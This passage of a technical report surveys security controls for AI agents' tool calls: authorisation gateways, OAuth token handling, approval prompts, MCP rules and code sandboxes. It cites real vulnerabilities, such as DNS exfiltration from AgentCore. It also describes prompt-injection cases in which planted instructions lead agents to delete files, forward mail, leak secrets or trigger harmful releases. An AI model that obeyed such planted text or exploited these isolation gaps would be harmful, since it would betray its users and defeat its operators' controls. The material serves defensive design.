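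Sharma and colleagues' system, PAuth, treats the user's request as the permission instead of using scopes. Suppose someone asks an agent to pay a quarter of their Citi balance from their Chase account. Chase uses a language model to translate the request into the call it should expect, a payment to Citi of the balance divided by four. Citi signs the balance it reports, so the agent can't alter it. If the balance is $400, Chase accepts a payment of $100 but asks the user about a payment of $101.

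In a test, PAuth accepted all 100 harmless tasks and blocked all 634 altered calls. But it makes the demanding assumptions that the request is unambiguous, that the user reviews it carefully, and that each service has a model that translates it correctly. Sharma and colleagues expect most translation errors to cause an extra question to the user rather than a wrongful payment. PAuth also suits specific requests such as "pay a quarter of my balance", which implies one exact call, better than open-ended ones such as "deal with today's support tickets", which gives a service very little to check a refund against.

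Redpanda's proxy doesn't need the cooperation of outside services. Millstone and colleagues ran 3,621 trials with four models on simulated versions of Jira and ServiceNow, two systems for tracking work. They counted a trial as a failure if protected data reached the model or appeared exactly in its answer, or if the agent completed a forbidden change. With rules only in the prompt, 57.6% of trials failed, compared with 0.2% when the proxy was added. When the researchers gave each family of scenarios equal weight, the reduction was 41.2 percentage points. Putting the rules in the prompt cut exact disclosures in final answers from 27.5% to 3.7%, but barely changed how often protected data reached the model (55.1% without the rules, 52.1% with them).

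The proxy also reduced the share of requests that the agents fulfilled, from 79.1% to 60.9%. Those figures include requests that the policy was supposed to stop. The share of trials that were both safe and useful rose from 22.0% to 58.9%. Only five of the 71 test tasks should have passed through unchanged, so the experiment can't show how often the proxy would interfere with ordinary work. Millstone and colleagues work for the company that runs the production version.

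*Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (Leong, 2026) tested what attackers can still do when such checks work as intended. Leong gave agents a tool for deleting files and put a checking layer around them that accepted only signed messages and allowed a deletion only if the agent held a token for the folder in question. The layer rejected all 750 forged, altered, replayed or unsigned messages before a model could read them. It also stopped all 83 attempts to delete something outside the permitted folder. In 34 of these, the path appeared to be inside the folder but led elsewhere, and a simple check of the path's text would have let them through.

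In another 42 trials, an agent with a valid token received a properly signed message containing an adversarial request to delete files inside the permitted folder. The agent deleted them in 31 trials, and the number rose to 36 when Leong raised the model's output limit. The layer had applied its policy correctly each time. The refund policy has the same limitation, since it would allow a $90 refund whether the customer deserved it or a planted instruction asked for it. The perfect scores on the other tests show that the code worked as Leong designed it, but not that it would withstand an attacker who adapts to it.

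### False denials

Stricter rules also stop more legitimate work. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) presents a layer that scans the arguments of each call for signs of an attack and then applies a policy. The layer blocked all 48 attacks in the test set, with a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, but it also blocked 6 of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). All six were database queries with an "or" condition, which resembles a common attack.

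Even a 1.2% error rate is disruptive, because agents make so many calls. If the errors were independent, a task with 20 calls would have about a 21% chance of at least one error. At the volume Snap reported in October, 1.6 million calls a week, that rate would mean about 19,000 false denials weekly. Real errors tend to cluster, as those six did, so an administrator can remove many of them with one exception. But an exception for "or" conditions may also let through some of the attacks the rule was meant to catch.

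### Do people read approval requests?

Holding a call for approval helps only if the person reads the request. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. Those users may have approved without reading, or the agent may have asked mostly for reasonable things. A better test would mix harmful requests with ordinary ones and count how many of the harmful ones people refuse. Sharma and colleagues argue that users turn on automatic approval because they can't realistically check a stream of low-level calls. This is plausible, particularly for long tasks, but the 93% figure doesn't establish it.

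The layer can make it easier for reviewers to read approval requests carefully. Surapani and colleagues recommend keeping approvals for decisions that matter and showing the exact arguments, the data involved and the sources that influenced the request. The reviewer should be able to edit or narrow the call as well as approve or refuse it. In AEGIS, the agent stops completely for up to five minutes while a reviewer looks at the call. Millstone and colleagues want an approval to cover only the exact call the layer held, so that the agent can't get approval for one amount and then send another. They also suggest that a company should review its policy when approval requests increase. For a $350 refund, it would help to show how much the agent has already refunded that day, because the reviewer might notice a pattern the rules don't cover.

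## Whose credentials does the layer use, and for whom?

Once the layer has allowed a call, it has to choose a credential to attach. The wrong choice can undo a correct policy decision, because the outside service authorises the call based on the credential it receives. If an intern's agent asks for a customer record and the layer attaches an administrator's token, Salesforce treats the request as the administrator's.

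### What the vault stores

For a service that uses OAuth, the vault usually holds an access token and a refresh token for each user. The layer attaches the access token to requests, and this token often expires within hours. The refresh token lasts much longer. The layer sends it only to the authorisation server, which issues tokens, to get a new access token without making the user log in again. The vault also holds API keys, many of which never expire, and the secrets of service accounts.

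Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) recommends short-lived access tokens, because a leaked one soon stops working. This helps less if the leak is from the vault, which also stores refresh tokens. Someone who copies a refresh token, along with any secret needed to use it, can keep obtaining access tokens until somebody revokes the refresh token.

One remedy is rotation, in which the authorisation server replaces the refresh token every time a program uses it. The MCP rules require rotation for public clients, which are programs that can't keep a secret, such as an app on a laptop. With rotation, if two copies of a gateway renew the same token at once, the slower one may present a refresh token that has just stopped working. Some services treat this as a sign of theft and cancel the connection, so the gateway has to ensure that only one copy renews a token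 at a time.

In Kumar and colleagues' gateway, the program around the model gets a session handle instead of a token. A stolen Salesforce token would work directly against Salesforce, whereas a stolen handle would work only through the gateway and only while the session lasted. Calls made with the handle would still have to pass the gateway's checks, and the operator could end the session.

The same gateway offers two less protective options. A program can present a token it already has from the company's login system, or it can have the gateway run the login and return the resulting token. Both make existing programs easier to connect, but they leave a token on the client that somebody could steal.

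### Three identity flows

Kumar and colleagues start with a server that offers Office 365 tools. An employee asks an assistant to summarise their unread mail, and an automated job compiles a team calendar every night. The employee's call should reach only the employee's mailbox. The job runs with nobody present and should not be able to act as any employee. One server handles both, so the company doesn't have to maintain two sets of tools on separate servers. The gateway selects the credential based on the caller's login.

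The design has three flows:

| Flow | What the caller presents | What the gateway attaches | Who the outside service sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user acting as themselves | A session handle from a personal login | The user's own token | The user |
| An automation | A token for its service account | A key that administrators stored in advance | The service account |
| A user acting through a service account | A session handle from a personal login | The service account's credential | The service account |

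When a tool call runs under an employee's own identity, the gateway checks whether they may use the mail tool. The mail service then applies the permissions it already has for that person to determine which messages they may read. The company therefore doesn't need to copy every mailbox permission into the gateway and keep the copy up to date.

For an automation such as a nightly job, administrators put the outside service's key into the gateway when they set up the server. The job logs in to the gateway with its own service account and never handles that key. It also can't obtain a user's token through the normal login, because a person has to complete it. If a configuration mistake removed that requirement, the job could read an employee's private mail.

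A user sometimes has to act through a service account because the outside system has no account for that person. Suppose a company's data warehouse accepts calls only from an account named "finance-reports", which can read the revenue of every region. An analyst asks an agent for last quarter's figures. The gateway should proceed in this order:

```
user = the person behind this session
if user may not use "finance-reports":  deny
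credential = vault entry for "finance-reports"
send the call with the credential
log the user, "finance-reports" and the call
```

The entitlement check in the second line has to come before the gateway attaches the credential, because the warehouse can't make up for a missing check. A request with the "finance-reports" credential looks the same whether it came from the finance director or an intern, and the warehouse answers both. Without the check, anyone who could reach the tool would have all of the account's access. If the gateway checked only after sending the call, the data would already have come back. If it checked after attaching the credential but before sending the call, a fault in the check would leave a fully authorised request ready to go.

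Kumar and colleagues think most naive designs fail in this flow, but they cite no cases. Their check determines whether a person may use the account, but not how much of the account's access that person should have. An analyst who should see only European revenue gets the same access as one who should see everything. The company could create a service account for each region or add a rule about the call's arguments, as in the refund policy. The warehouse's log shows only "finance-reports", so the gateway's log may be the only record of who asked.

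### A token that names both the user and the agent

A similar problem arises when an agent uses a person's own token. If an employee called Priya lets an agent use hers, the logs show Priya making every call, including those she never saw. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, the 2020 standard also known as RFC 8693, call this impersonation, because the receiving service can't distinguish the agent from the user. They contrast it with delegation, in which the agent keeps its own identity and the token names both parties. The relevant part of a delegated token could look like this:

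```
{
  "aud": "https://gateway.example.com",
  "sub": "priya@example.com",
  "act": { "sub": "support-agent" }
}
```

The "sub" (subject) field names the user whose authority the token carries. The "act" (actor) field names the agent using that authority. The "aud" (audience) field names the service that should accept the token. The login system signs the token, so the agent can't change any of these fields without invalidating the signature.

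In Kumar and colleagues' system, Priya logs in through the agent's application, which receives a token that names her. The agent sends this token to the login system and asks for a second one to use at the gateway. The login system checks the first token and issues the second with the "act" field added. Kumar and colleagues report that the most common configuration mistake is requiring the first token to name the gateway as its audience. The first token's audience is the agent's application, because the gateway becomes involved only afterwards.

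The login system should also verify which program is asking to exchange a token. Jones and colleagues warn that otherwise anyone who holds a stolen token can trade it for others.

With both names in the log, an investigator can separate what Priya did by hand from what the agent did for her. The investigator can also find everything a faulty agent did across all its users, and an administrator can block that agent without locking Priya out. But a delegated token doesn't show that Priya wanted a particular call. The log would contain the same two names if a planted instruction in a support ticket had caused the call.

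When an agent passes work to a sub-agent, the login system can nest one "act" field inside another in the token it issues. Kumar and colleagues describe the result as a complete trail of who delegated to whom. The trail is more useful for investigations than for prevention, because Jones and colleagues' standard lets a service base its access decision only on the token's main fields and the current actor. Earlier actors are listed only for information, so a service that trusts the sub-agent should not refuse a call just because an agent it distrusts appears earlier in the chain. A company that wants to block such calls has to do so before the login system issues the token.

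A token created by an exchange can also keep working after somebody revokes the original. The exchange doesn't tie the two tokens closely together, and the standard doesn't require the new one to stop working when the original is revoked. If Priya's employer cancelled her first token, the agent's token might still work. Short lifetimes reduce this problem, and one of the standard's examples uses a token that expires after a minute.

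The audit trail may also end at the gateway, because an outside service that issues its own tokens may record only the user. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, argues that existing standards provide the "act" field but no consistent way to use it across token types. The document is one person's proposal and has not been adopted as a standard.

### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that has some authority and is led to use it by someone who lacks that authority. The name comes from Hardy's 1988 article *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a lightly altered story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

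Tymshare's customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics in a file in its own directory, so Tymshare's staff gave it permission to write to that directory, which also held the company's billing records. A customer learned the name of the billing file and told the compiler to send the debugging output there. The operating system let the compiler overwrite the billing records because the compiler had permission to change that file, even though the customer did not.

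Hardy points out that the code for writing the debugging output was correct until the staff gave the compiler its extra permission. From then on, the compiler had two sources of authority, the customer's and its own, and no way to indicate which one it was using for a given file.

A gateway has the same weakness on a larger scale. It can use every credential in its vault, but should use only a few of them for any one caller. The argument of a tool call, such as a customer number or the name of a mailbox, corresponds to the file name in Hardy's story. If the gateway uses one powerful Salesforce token for everyone, an intern's agent can access a record that the intern shouldn't see just by naming it.

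Tymshare tried adding a command that let the compiler choose between its two authorities, but some programs needed more than two, and the rules became complicated. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that identify a resource and grant permission to use it. In Hardy's version, the customer gives the compiler a capability for the output file, and a customer without a capability for the billing file can't give the compiler one.

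Letting users act as themselves captures part of this idea. The gateway selects the caller's token, so a request for someone else's mailbox fails at the mail service. A token is still much broader than one of Hardy's capabilities, because it usually covers everything the user can do within its scopes. When a user acts through a service account, the gateway again uses authority that the caller doesn't have, so the entitlement check has to prevent the confusion.

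All of this depends on the gateway identifying the caller correctly. If the model could supply the user's name as an argument, it could select another person's token. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* covers a related risk with state handles, which are identifiers, such as a shopping cart number, that a server issues so that a later call can continue earlier work. Unlike the session handle in Kumar and colleagues' gateway, a state handle is an ordinary tool argument, which the model can normally read. The guidance therefore prohibits servers from treating a state handle as proof of identity, and recommends storing the cart under a user ID taken from a verified token, so that somebody who guesses the cart number can't open the cart.

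Surapani and colleagues count prompt injection as another variant of the confused deputy, because a stranger's text makes the agent act with the user's authority. Choosing the right credential doesn't help much here. If a planted instruction makes Priya's agent forward her mail, the gateway correctly attaches Priya's token, so any protection has to come from the rules about which actions are allowed.

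### Consent that one program inherits from another

A confused deputy problem can also arise while a user is connecting an account. Before a program can use OAuth, its developer registers it with the outside service, which assigns it a client ID. A gateway may use one client ID with a service for all the agent programs that connect through it, so they appear to the service as a single client.

Suppose Priya connects her calendar through the gateway for a scheduling assistant, and the calendar service stores a cookie in her browser to remember that she approved the gateway. An attacker then registers another program with the gateway and gets Priya to open a link that starts a new connection. The calendar service recognises the gateway's client ID and skips the consent screen. If the gateway doesn't show its own consent screen, it gives the attacker's program access to her calendar, even though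 she approved the gateway only for the scheduling assistant.

According to the MCP guidance, the attack works only if four conditions hold: the gateway uses a fixed client ID, it lets new programs register themselves, the outside service stores the user's consent, and the gateway doesn't collect consent for each program. A gateway's operator has the most direct control over the last condition. The guidance requires the gateway to keep a list of the programs each user has approved and to check it before sending the user to the outside service. For a new program, the gateway shows its own consent page, which names the program, the scopes it requests and the address that will receive access. The gateway must also reject any address that differs from the one the program registered.

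The MCP maintainers deprecated the older method of automatic registration in July 2026. The consent rule is still relevant because the method remains available for compatibility and, according to MCP's guidance, the attack still applies to some proxies.

More consent pages also mean more interruptions, and users may approve them without reading, as they may with other permission prompts. Kumar and colleagues' gateway can optionally exchange an employee's existing login for a token to an internal system without opening the browser again. They consider this strictly better for user experience, but it removes a chance for the employee to notice an unfamiliar program, so the gateway's own record of approvals matters more.

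### Why the gateway may not forward the token it receives

The simplest way to build a gateway is to pass whatever token the caller sends on to the tool. The gateway then needs no credential vault, and requests still reach the outside service under the user's identity. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) prohibits this. An MCP server may accept only tokens issued for that server, and if it calls another service, it must use a separate token from that service's authorisation server.

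The rule limits the damage when a service gets hacked. If ten servers all accept the same tokens, an attacker who takes over the least secure one can collect tokens from its callers and use them at the other nine. If each server accepts only tokens that name it as the audience, the attacker can't use the collected tokens at the other servers, but can still misuse any upstream tokens the hacked server holds.

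Forwarding also makes logs less reliable. The outside service may attribute the gateway's requests to a different program, and the gateway may be unable to tell its own clients apart if it can't read the tokens they send. Request limits that depend on knowing which program is calling can also fail. The MCP guidance adds that a gateway that only forwards calls today may need security checks later, which are easier to add if it already uses separate tokens.

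Kumar and colleagues' option of letting a program bring its own login token can comply with the rule, but only if the token is valid for the gateway and the gateway obtains or selects another one before it calls a tool. An outsider usually can't verify this last step, because the tool can return a correct answer with either a forwarded token or a separate one.

The rule limits the damage from a compromised tool, but it increases what an attacker can steal from the gateway. A gateway that forwarded tokens would hold each one only for the length of a call, whereas one that follows the rule often keeps long-lived credentials for all its users.

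### Who registers the OAuth client?

The hosted platforms also face a choice of whose OAuth client to use. A company that builds a scheduling assistant can register its own client with Google and give the client ID and secret to the platform, or the platform can register one client and let all its customers use it. Each user has a separate token either way, so sharing a client does not give customers access to each other's mailboxes.

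Sharing the platform's registrations saves work. If 500 customers each connected 20 services, they would need 10,000 registrations of their own, but the platform could cover them all with 20. Some services also review an application before it may request sensitive scopes, which can take weeks. With the platform's registration, a developer can try a Gmail tool the same day. A platform's engineers may also handle the client secret more carefully than a small customer would.

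The main risk is that the outside service treats all the customers as one client. If it limits requests per client, one busy customer can use up the others' allowance. If it suspends the client because of one customer's abuse, every customer loses access, as happened with shared credentials for the social network X. A leaked client secret also affects every customer, and the platform has to replace it for all of them at once.

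Shared registration also confuses users. The consent screen shows the platform's name, not the scheduling assistant's, so a cautious user might refuse, while others get used to approving a name they don't recognise. To withdraw access later, a user has to remember that the unfamiliar name refers to the assistant. The fixed client ID also meets one of the four conditions for the consent attack.

A refresh token works only for the OAuth client that received it, so a customer that starts with the platform's client and later registers its own has to ask every user to connect again. It therefore makes sense to use the shared registration for a prototype and switch before there are many users, particularly for services the product can't do without.

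Some platforms may also share one API key among users for a service such as web search, where the results don't depend on who is asking. Users share more this way than with a shared OAuth client, which still has a separate token for each user. The outside service receives every call under a single account, and only the platform can identify which user made it, so a shared key is poorly suited to private data.

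A customer that owns its registration can disable it at Google without waiting for the platform or affecting other customers. A break-in at the platform could still expose the customer's client secret and the users' tokens, because the platform holds both in its vault.

### How MCP's authorisation rules developed

The first Model Context Protocol (2024) specification, dated 5 November 2024, had no rules for authentication or authorisation. Clients and servers could agree on their own methods. This partly explains why the servers in Kumar and colleagues' company were so inconsistent.

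The 26 March 2025 revision of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) added optional authorisation rules based on OAuth 2.1. These allowed a separate authorisation server, but in the main example the MCP server issued tokens itself, so a developer who only wanted to offer a calendar tool could end up running a small login system. If users logged in through another company, the MCP server also had to store that company's tokens, issue matching tokens of its own and handle the expiry of both.

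The revision of 18 June 2025 clarified the division of work by classing MCP servers as resource servers, which check tokens that an authorisation server issues (Model Context Protocol, 2025). Each protected server had to publish the location of its authorisation server. Clients had to state which MCP server they wanted a token for, so that a malicious server couldn't collect tokens for use elsewhere. The accompanying guidance already banned forwarding tokens and required per-client consent.

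In November 2025, the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol added a way for clients to request more scopes as they need them. An agent can begin with permission to read files. When it tries to change one, the server rejects the call and lists the missing scope, and the client asks the user to approve it. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) tells clients to combine the new scopes with those they requested earlier, so that the agent doesn't lose access it still needs. But this lets permissions build up. After six months, the token in the vault may cover every type of action the user has ever approved, although most tasks need only one or two.

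Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) presents the 28 July 2026 revision as "hardening authorization". Descope, which sells identity software, says the authorisation rules are mostly unchanged and the additions formalise what well-run systems already did. The changelog, Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), fits Descope's description better. It lists the new authorisation requirements among the minor changes, and they apply to clients and authorisation servers rather than MCP servers. For example, a client must now check that a login response came from the authorisation server it contacted, if the response names its sender.

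The people who run MCP servers still have plenty to do, but most of their duties come from the earlier revisions. If they turn authorisation on, they have to:

- publish the location of the authorisation server;
- check the token on every request and accept only tokens issued for their server;
- obtain separate tokens for any service they call, and store those tokens securely;
- collect consent for each self-registered program if they use a fixed client ID with an outside service.

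The July revision also removed sessions from the protocol. A server that needs to keep data between calls now has to issue a state handle, and it still has to check that the handle belongs to the caller.

A gateway is a server to the agents that call it and a client to the tools it calls, so its operator has the clients' duties as well. Those tools may use dozens of authorisation servers. The new check on login responses guards against a malicious authorisation server that tricks a client into sending it a code or token from a legitimate one. A gateway with many authorisation servers has more chances of encountering a malicious one than an agent with a single tool.

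Since March 2025, the protocol has no longer left authentication and authorisation entirely to the implementer, although Kumar and colleagues wrote in August 2026 that it did. But authorisation is still optional, so a server with no login can comply with the standard. The OAuth rules cover only servers reached over the web. For a server that runs on the same machine as the agent and communicates through standard input and output, the specification recommends reading credentials from the environment. Anthropic moved its agent service away from a similar arrangement because of prompt injection.

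## How is tool code isolated when many agents share the machines?

Some tool calls run code instead of sending a web request. A model may have written this code seconds earlier, possibly while following a planted instruction, and nobody has reviewed it. On a hosted platform, the same machine may be running code for many other customers.

A sandbox for such code has to prevent it from:

- taking over the host, which is the machine that runs the sandboxes;
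- reaching another tenant's files or processes;
- reading stored credentials;
- connecting to network addresses that the operator has not approved, since stolen data could leave that way.

The type of sandbox mostly determines how well it protects the host and other tenants. Protection for credentials and the network depends more on how the operator configures the sandbox.

### Three types of sandbox

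The types differ in how they treat the kernel, the core of an operating system. The kernel controls memory, disks and network connections, and programs use these by making requests called system calls.

An ordinary container gives a program its own view of files, processes and the network, but all the containers on a machine share the host's kernel. *Tracekit Box* (2026), a design for an agent sandbox, points out that a kernel bug affecting one container therefore affects them all. An operator can block system calls that a program doesn't need, but gVisor's documentation explains that such a filter has to fit the particular program, which is difficult when a model may write almost any code.

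gVisor is an open-source system that puts a second kernel, the Sentry, between the code and the host. If a program asks for its own process number, for example, the Sentry looks it up in its own table and replies without contacting the host. Other requests require the Sentry to make system calls of its own, but it can use only a restricted set and never passes the program's call straight through. To break out, an attacker would have to exploit both the Sentry and the host's kernel, which share no code.

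A virtual machine behaves like a separate computer with its own kernel. Firecracker, which AWS developed, runs small virtual machines called microVMs. Code that takes over the kernel inside a microVM still has to get past the virtual machine monitor, the program on the host that provides the virtual hardware. AWS left out graphics and included few devices beyond a network card and a disk, so that attackers have less code to target. AWS's Lambda and Fargate services use Firecracker, as do the agent sandboxes from E2B and Vercel, according to *SideKernel* (2026).

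| Type | What the code shares with the host | What one flaw could expose | Start-up time and memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary container | The host's kernel | The host and every container on it | The baseline, with no second kernel |
| gVisor | The host's kernel, but only through the Sentry | A flaw in the Sentry exposes a restricted set of host calls | A small, mostly fixed amount of extra memory; little start-up time beyond the container's own |
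| Firecracker microVM | The hardware and the virtual machine monitor | A flaw in the inner kernel exposes one microVM; a flaw in the monitor may expose the host | Under 125 milliseconds and under 5 MB of overhead |

The Firecracker figures come from its developers' paper, *Firecracker*, which also reports creating up to 150 microVMs per second on one host. The overhead of 1,000 microVMs would be less than 5 GB. gVisor's documentation says virtual machines use a lot of resources, because each needs a full kernel and memory set aside in advance. Both claims can be true because the overhead figure excludes the memory given to the code and its kernel. In one test, E2B's microVM had about half a gigabyte of that memory, roughly a hundred times the overhead.

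gVisor can claim and release memory as the code runs. Calculations run at full speed, according to gVisor's *Performance Guide*, but programs that make many system calls slow down. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a healthcare deployment, reports an extra 2 to 5 milliseconds per new connection and 20 to 40% more time for reading files in sequence. The agents there spent 500 to 3,000 milliseconds waiting for each model response, so users would hardly notice. A job that searched thousands of files would suffer more.

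For most agents, speed is a weak reason to run untrusted code in an ordinary container, because even a microVM starts in less time than a model usually takes to reply. It is therefore practical to give every job a new microVM.

### How often each type has failed

*AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) compared five products on the same machine and counted the flaws published in the 24 months to 20 May 2026 for their underlying software. The program that starts ordinary containers, runc, had four, all of which could help code escape to the host. gVisor had three, none of them an escape. Firecracker had two, both from 2026. One could corrupt Firecracker's own memory, and the other could let an attacker overwrite files on the host. Nobody had published a complete attack that used either flaw to take over a host.

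The Linux kernel had about 3,500 published flaws in the same period. Those that an ordinary program can trigger directly threaten containers, but gVisor and microVMs stop most of them from affecting the host.

These counts are too small to rank gVisor against Firecracker, and they depend on how hard people have looked for flaws. A third microVM system, libkrun, had no published flaws, but Andronchik and Lokhmakov did not count this in its favour because its developers don't run the automated tests that find many such flaws.

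They also ran 28 checks for leaks of host information that a sandbox should hide. The container product failed ten and gVisor failed two. Two of the three microVM products failed none, and the third failed one. The container product revealed the serial numbers of the host's disks. Such leaks help an attacker identify the machine and look for known weaknesses, though they don't let code escape.

A product's settings can weaken a good design or make a poor one worse. The container product, Daytona, started its containers in a privileged mode that turned off several standard protections. E2B had not updated the default copy of Firecracker in its self-hosted version for 399 days, although Firecracker's developers release fixes on the day they announce a flaw. An operator therefore has to check the running version as well as the type of sandbox the vendor advertises.

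*Tracekit Box* calls hardware virtualisation the strongest isolation that still starts fast enough for every job. gVisor's *Security Model* disputes the general idea that virtualisation hardware makes a system safer, because virtual machines can rely on complicated code in the host. The evidence favours virtual machines and gVisor over ordinary containers, but doesn't show which of the two is safer.

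### Keeping tenants and tools apart

A sandbox protects what is outside it but does not protect the programs inside it from each other, so gVisor's documentation recommends a separate sandbox for each customer's code. If two customers shared a sandbox, an attacker who exploited a bug in one customer's program could read the other customer's files without escaping the sandbox.

Separate sandboxes on the same machine still share a processor. In a side-channel attack, a program infers another program's data from traces such as timing differences. gVisor doesn't prevent these attacks, and its developers point out that virtual machines have the same problem. Operators rely on fixes to the host's kernel and hardware, or they can give a customer a machine that nobody else uses. Andronchik and Lokhmakov left out both side channels and attacks between tenants, so their results are little help in judging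 whether one customer of a hosted platform could reach another.

Tools that belong to the same customer may need separation too. *Secure Tool Execution and Development*, from the data company Cloudera, describes how its Agent Studio product used to run its own tools and its customers' tools in one shared environment. The tools could access files on the host and inherited its environment variables, settings that often include passwords and keys. A tool for formatting reports could therefore have read a database password it didn't need.

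Cloudera now runs each tool in its own environment with cleaned-up variables. A tool can read only from designated project directories and write only to its own output directory. Cloudera says it made the change to prevent credential exposure and data leakage, but doesn't report that either happened. It lists limits on files, variables and processes, but none on network addresses.

### How Anthropic separated its agent service

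Anthropic's Managed Agents had a similar weakness when it still kept credentials in the same container as everything else. This design was easy to build because the loop that calls the model could edit files directly and the engineers didn't have to design connections between services.

It was hard to operate, though. Anthropic lost the session whenever a container failed. When one stopped responding, engineers couldn't tell whether the loop had a bug, the network had dropped data or the container had failed. To find out, they had to open a command line inside the container, which often held a user's data. Customers who wanted Claude to work on systems in their own network had to connect that network to Anthropic's or run the loop themselves.

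The shared container was also a security problem. An attacker who used a planted instruction to obtain the tokens could start new, unrestricted sessions with them. Anthropic moved the tokens out of the code's reach. It could have issued tokens with fewer permissions instead, but it did not want to rely on guesses about what Claude could not do with a limited token, which become less reliable as models improve.

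In the current design, the loop runs outside the sandbox and calls it like any other tool. An attacker who controls the sandbox can't read the vault or rewrite the session's log from there, because both are stored elsewhere.

The change also made the service faster. Previously, every session had to wait for its container to start and copy the code repository, even if Claude only needed to answer a question. Now the loop requests a sandbox only when Claude needs one. The median wait for the first output fell by about 60%, and the 95th percentile, which reflects the slowest sessions, fell by over 90%. Anthropic gives no times in seconds. The gain comes from skipping or delaying the container's start, so a service whose sessions all run code immediately would benefit much less.

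### How a proxy hides the token

Before Claude can search Salesforce tickets, the customer links the session to a vault that holds the Salesforce token. The vault accepts new secrets but never returns them to the customer's program. The loop sends Claude's search to the proxy with a different token, which identifies only the session. The proxy finds the vault credential that matches the server's address, uses it for the request and returns only the tickets, so the Salesforce token never enters the sandbox.

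Pluto Security (2026), a company that examined Managed Agents from inside the sandbox that April, considers this the service's strongest security property, but found that it protects only secrets in the vault. Claude could read environment variables, files the customer had attached, and the instructions at the start of the session, so a password in any of these places was exposed.

Anthropic handles Git, the system for sharing code, differently. It uses the repository's token to copy the code while setting up the sandbox, then configures Git so that Claude can upload changes without handling the token. Anthropic doesn't explain whether a program in the sandbox could find the token in Git's settings, so this protection is less clear than the vault's.

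### Limiting where code can connect

Managed Agents sends the sandbox's outgoing traffic through a second proxy, which can check each destination against a list of approved addresses. Pluto Security tried to bypass the proxy and failed. The sandbox couldn't look up addresses by itself, and a firewall dropped direct connections. The firewall also blocked the internal address where programs on a cloud machine can often get credentials.

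Pluto Security approved one address and found six more on the list of allowed addresses, all for services Anthropic uses, such as error reporting. One belonged to a test version of Anthropic's own system. Any program in the sandbox could read the full list, so an attacker could learn where to send data. Anthropic can read the traffic because the proxy decrypts it for inspection.

These restrictions were optional in the version Pluto Security tested. By default, code could connect to any public address, and Claude could use all eight built-in tools without a person's approval. Only tools from outside MCP servers required approval. A customer who followed the quick-start instructions therefore got a well-isolated sandbox with unrestricted access to the public internet.

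Even a short list of approved addresses limits where the code can send data but not what it sends. If the list includes a site where anyone can create an account and post files, a planted instruction can cause the code to post confidential files there.

### What isolated code can still do

Goel (2026) argues in *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* that many of the risks come from authority that agents inherit, not software flaws. Even when a sandbox works perfectly, code inside it can use a valid credential to delete a database.

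Goel tested this with an agent running on GPT-5.1 whose environment variables contained secrets. The secrets leaked into the agent's output, logs or network requests in all ten runs. After Goel removed them from the environment, they leaked in none, and the agent still completed its task every time, showing that the task didn't require them. The test used one model and artificial tasks, so it doesn't show how often real agents leak credentials.

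Removing secrets is harder when the agent needs some access to do its job. Goel describes a coding agent that can ask an automated system to test and release software. The agent may run in a tightly restricted container, but the release system runs elsewhere, with production credentials and permission to change the live product. A planted instruction could lead the agent to request a harmful release, which the agent's sandbox would not stop.

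Managed Agents has a similar gap for custom tools, which run in the customer's application. The sandbox and its network limits don't apply there, so the application has to check each request itself. In general, an operator has to decide separately what the code can reach and what it may do there, using the policies and credentials the layer controls.

### Flaws in hosted sandboxes and gateways

A flaw in Amazon's AgentCore shows how a sandbox can leak data without code escaping from it. AgentCore's Code Interpreter runs agents' code in Firecracker microVMs, and AWS advertised its "Sandbox" network mode as "complete isolation with no external access". According to BeyondTrust's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter's 'Sandbox' mode allows DNS queries* (2026), code in this mode could still make lookups of outside internet addresses, which could carry data out and commands in.

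BeyondTrust, a security company, reported the flaw on 1 September 2025. AWS released a fix in November, withdrew it, and decided in December to correct the documentation instead. It said the service was working as expected, because the code needed lookups to reach Amazon's S3 file storage. BeyondTrust published its findings in March 2026, and AWS closed the route on 15 April, seven and a half months after the first report.

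The possible damage depended on the permissions the customer had given the code. BeyondTrust found that a default role in AWS's starter kit could read every S3 file and every stored secret in the customer's account. An attacker running code under that role could have sent out far more than the current task's data. According to Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research group, AWS later added a warning that the default roles are meant for development and testing.

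Unit 42 independently found the same network flaw and a weakness in how AgentCore protected credentials. Each microVM has an internal service that supplies the credentials for its role. This service answered simple requests without requiring a session token, so a common type of web flaw in an agent's application could have exposed the credentials. Since 14 February 2026, newly deployed agents have used a version that requires the token. The Code Interpreter still offered both versions, although code running there can request the role's credentials from either one.

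A flaw in AWS's Python software for AgentCore had a narrower effect. In versions before 1.18.1, the function for installing packages could let a logged-in user run unintended commands, according to AWS's *CVE-2026-16796* (2026). The input check failed, but the commands ran inside the sandbox, where AWS expects untrusted code to run.

Docker's MCP Gateway had a more serious flaw, because the gateway itself creates the containers that hold MCP servers. CERT-Renater's *Argument injection via OCI image label YAML in Docker MCP Gateway* (2026) reproduces Docker's advisory. The gateway read a description in each container image, the package from which it starts a container, and accepted settings that only the operator should have been able to choose, including access to the host's files. A malicious image could therefore give its author full control of the host if the victim used the image or a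 catalogue that included it.

The boundary between container and host failed before the container started, so a restriction the gateway placed on programs inside the container did not help. Zero Day Initiative's *Docker MCP Plugin OCI Image Label Parsing Argument Injection Remote Code Execution* (2026) confirms the flaw and gives 20 May 2026 as the date it was reported to Docker. Docker fixed it in version 0.42.2, which reads only descriptive information from the image and ignores settings that control how the container runs.

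An earlier flaw in the same gateway exposed the tools instead of the host. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-64443* (2025), a malicious website could use a visitor's browser to reach MCP servers behind the gateway if the gateway was accepting network connections. The default mode didn't accept them, so it was safe. Docker fixed the flaw in version 0.28.0.

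## Who should retry a failed tool call, and how are repeated actions avoided?

Retrying a failed tool call often works. The model, the program around it, the gateway and the library that sends the web request can each retry it.

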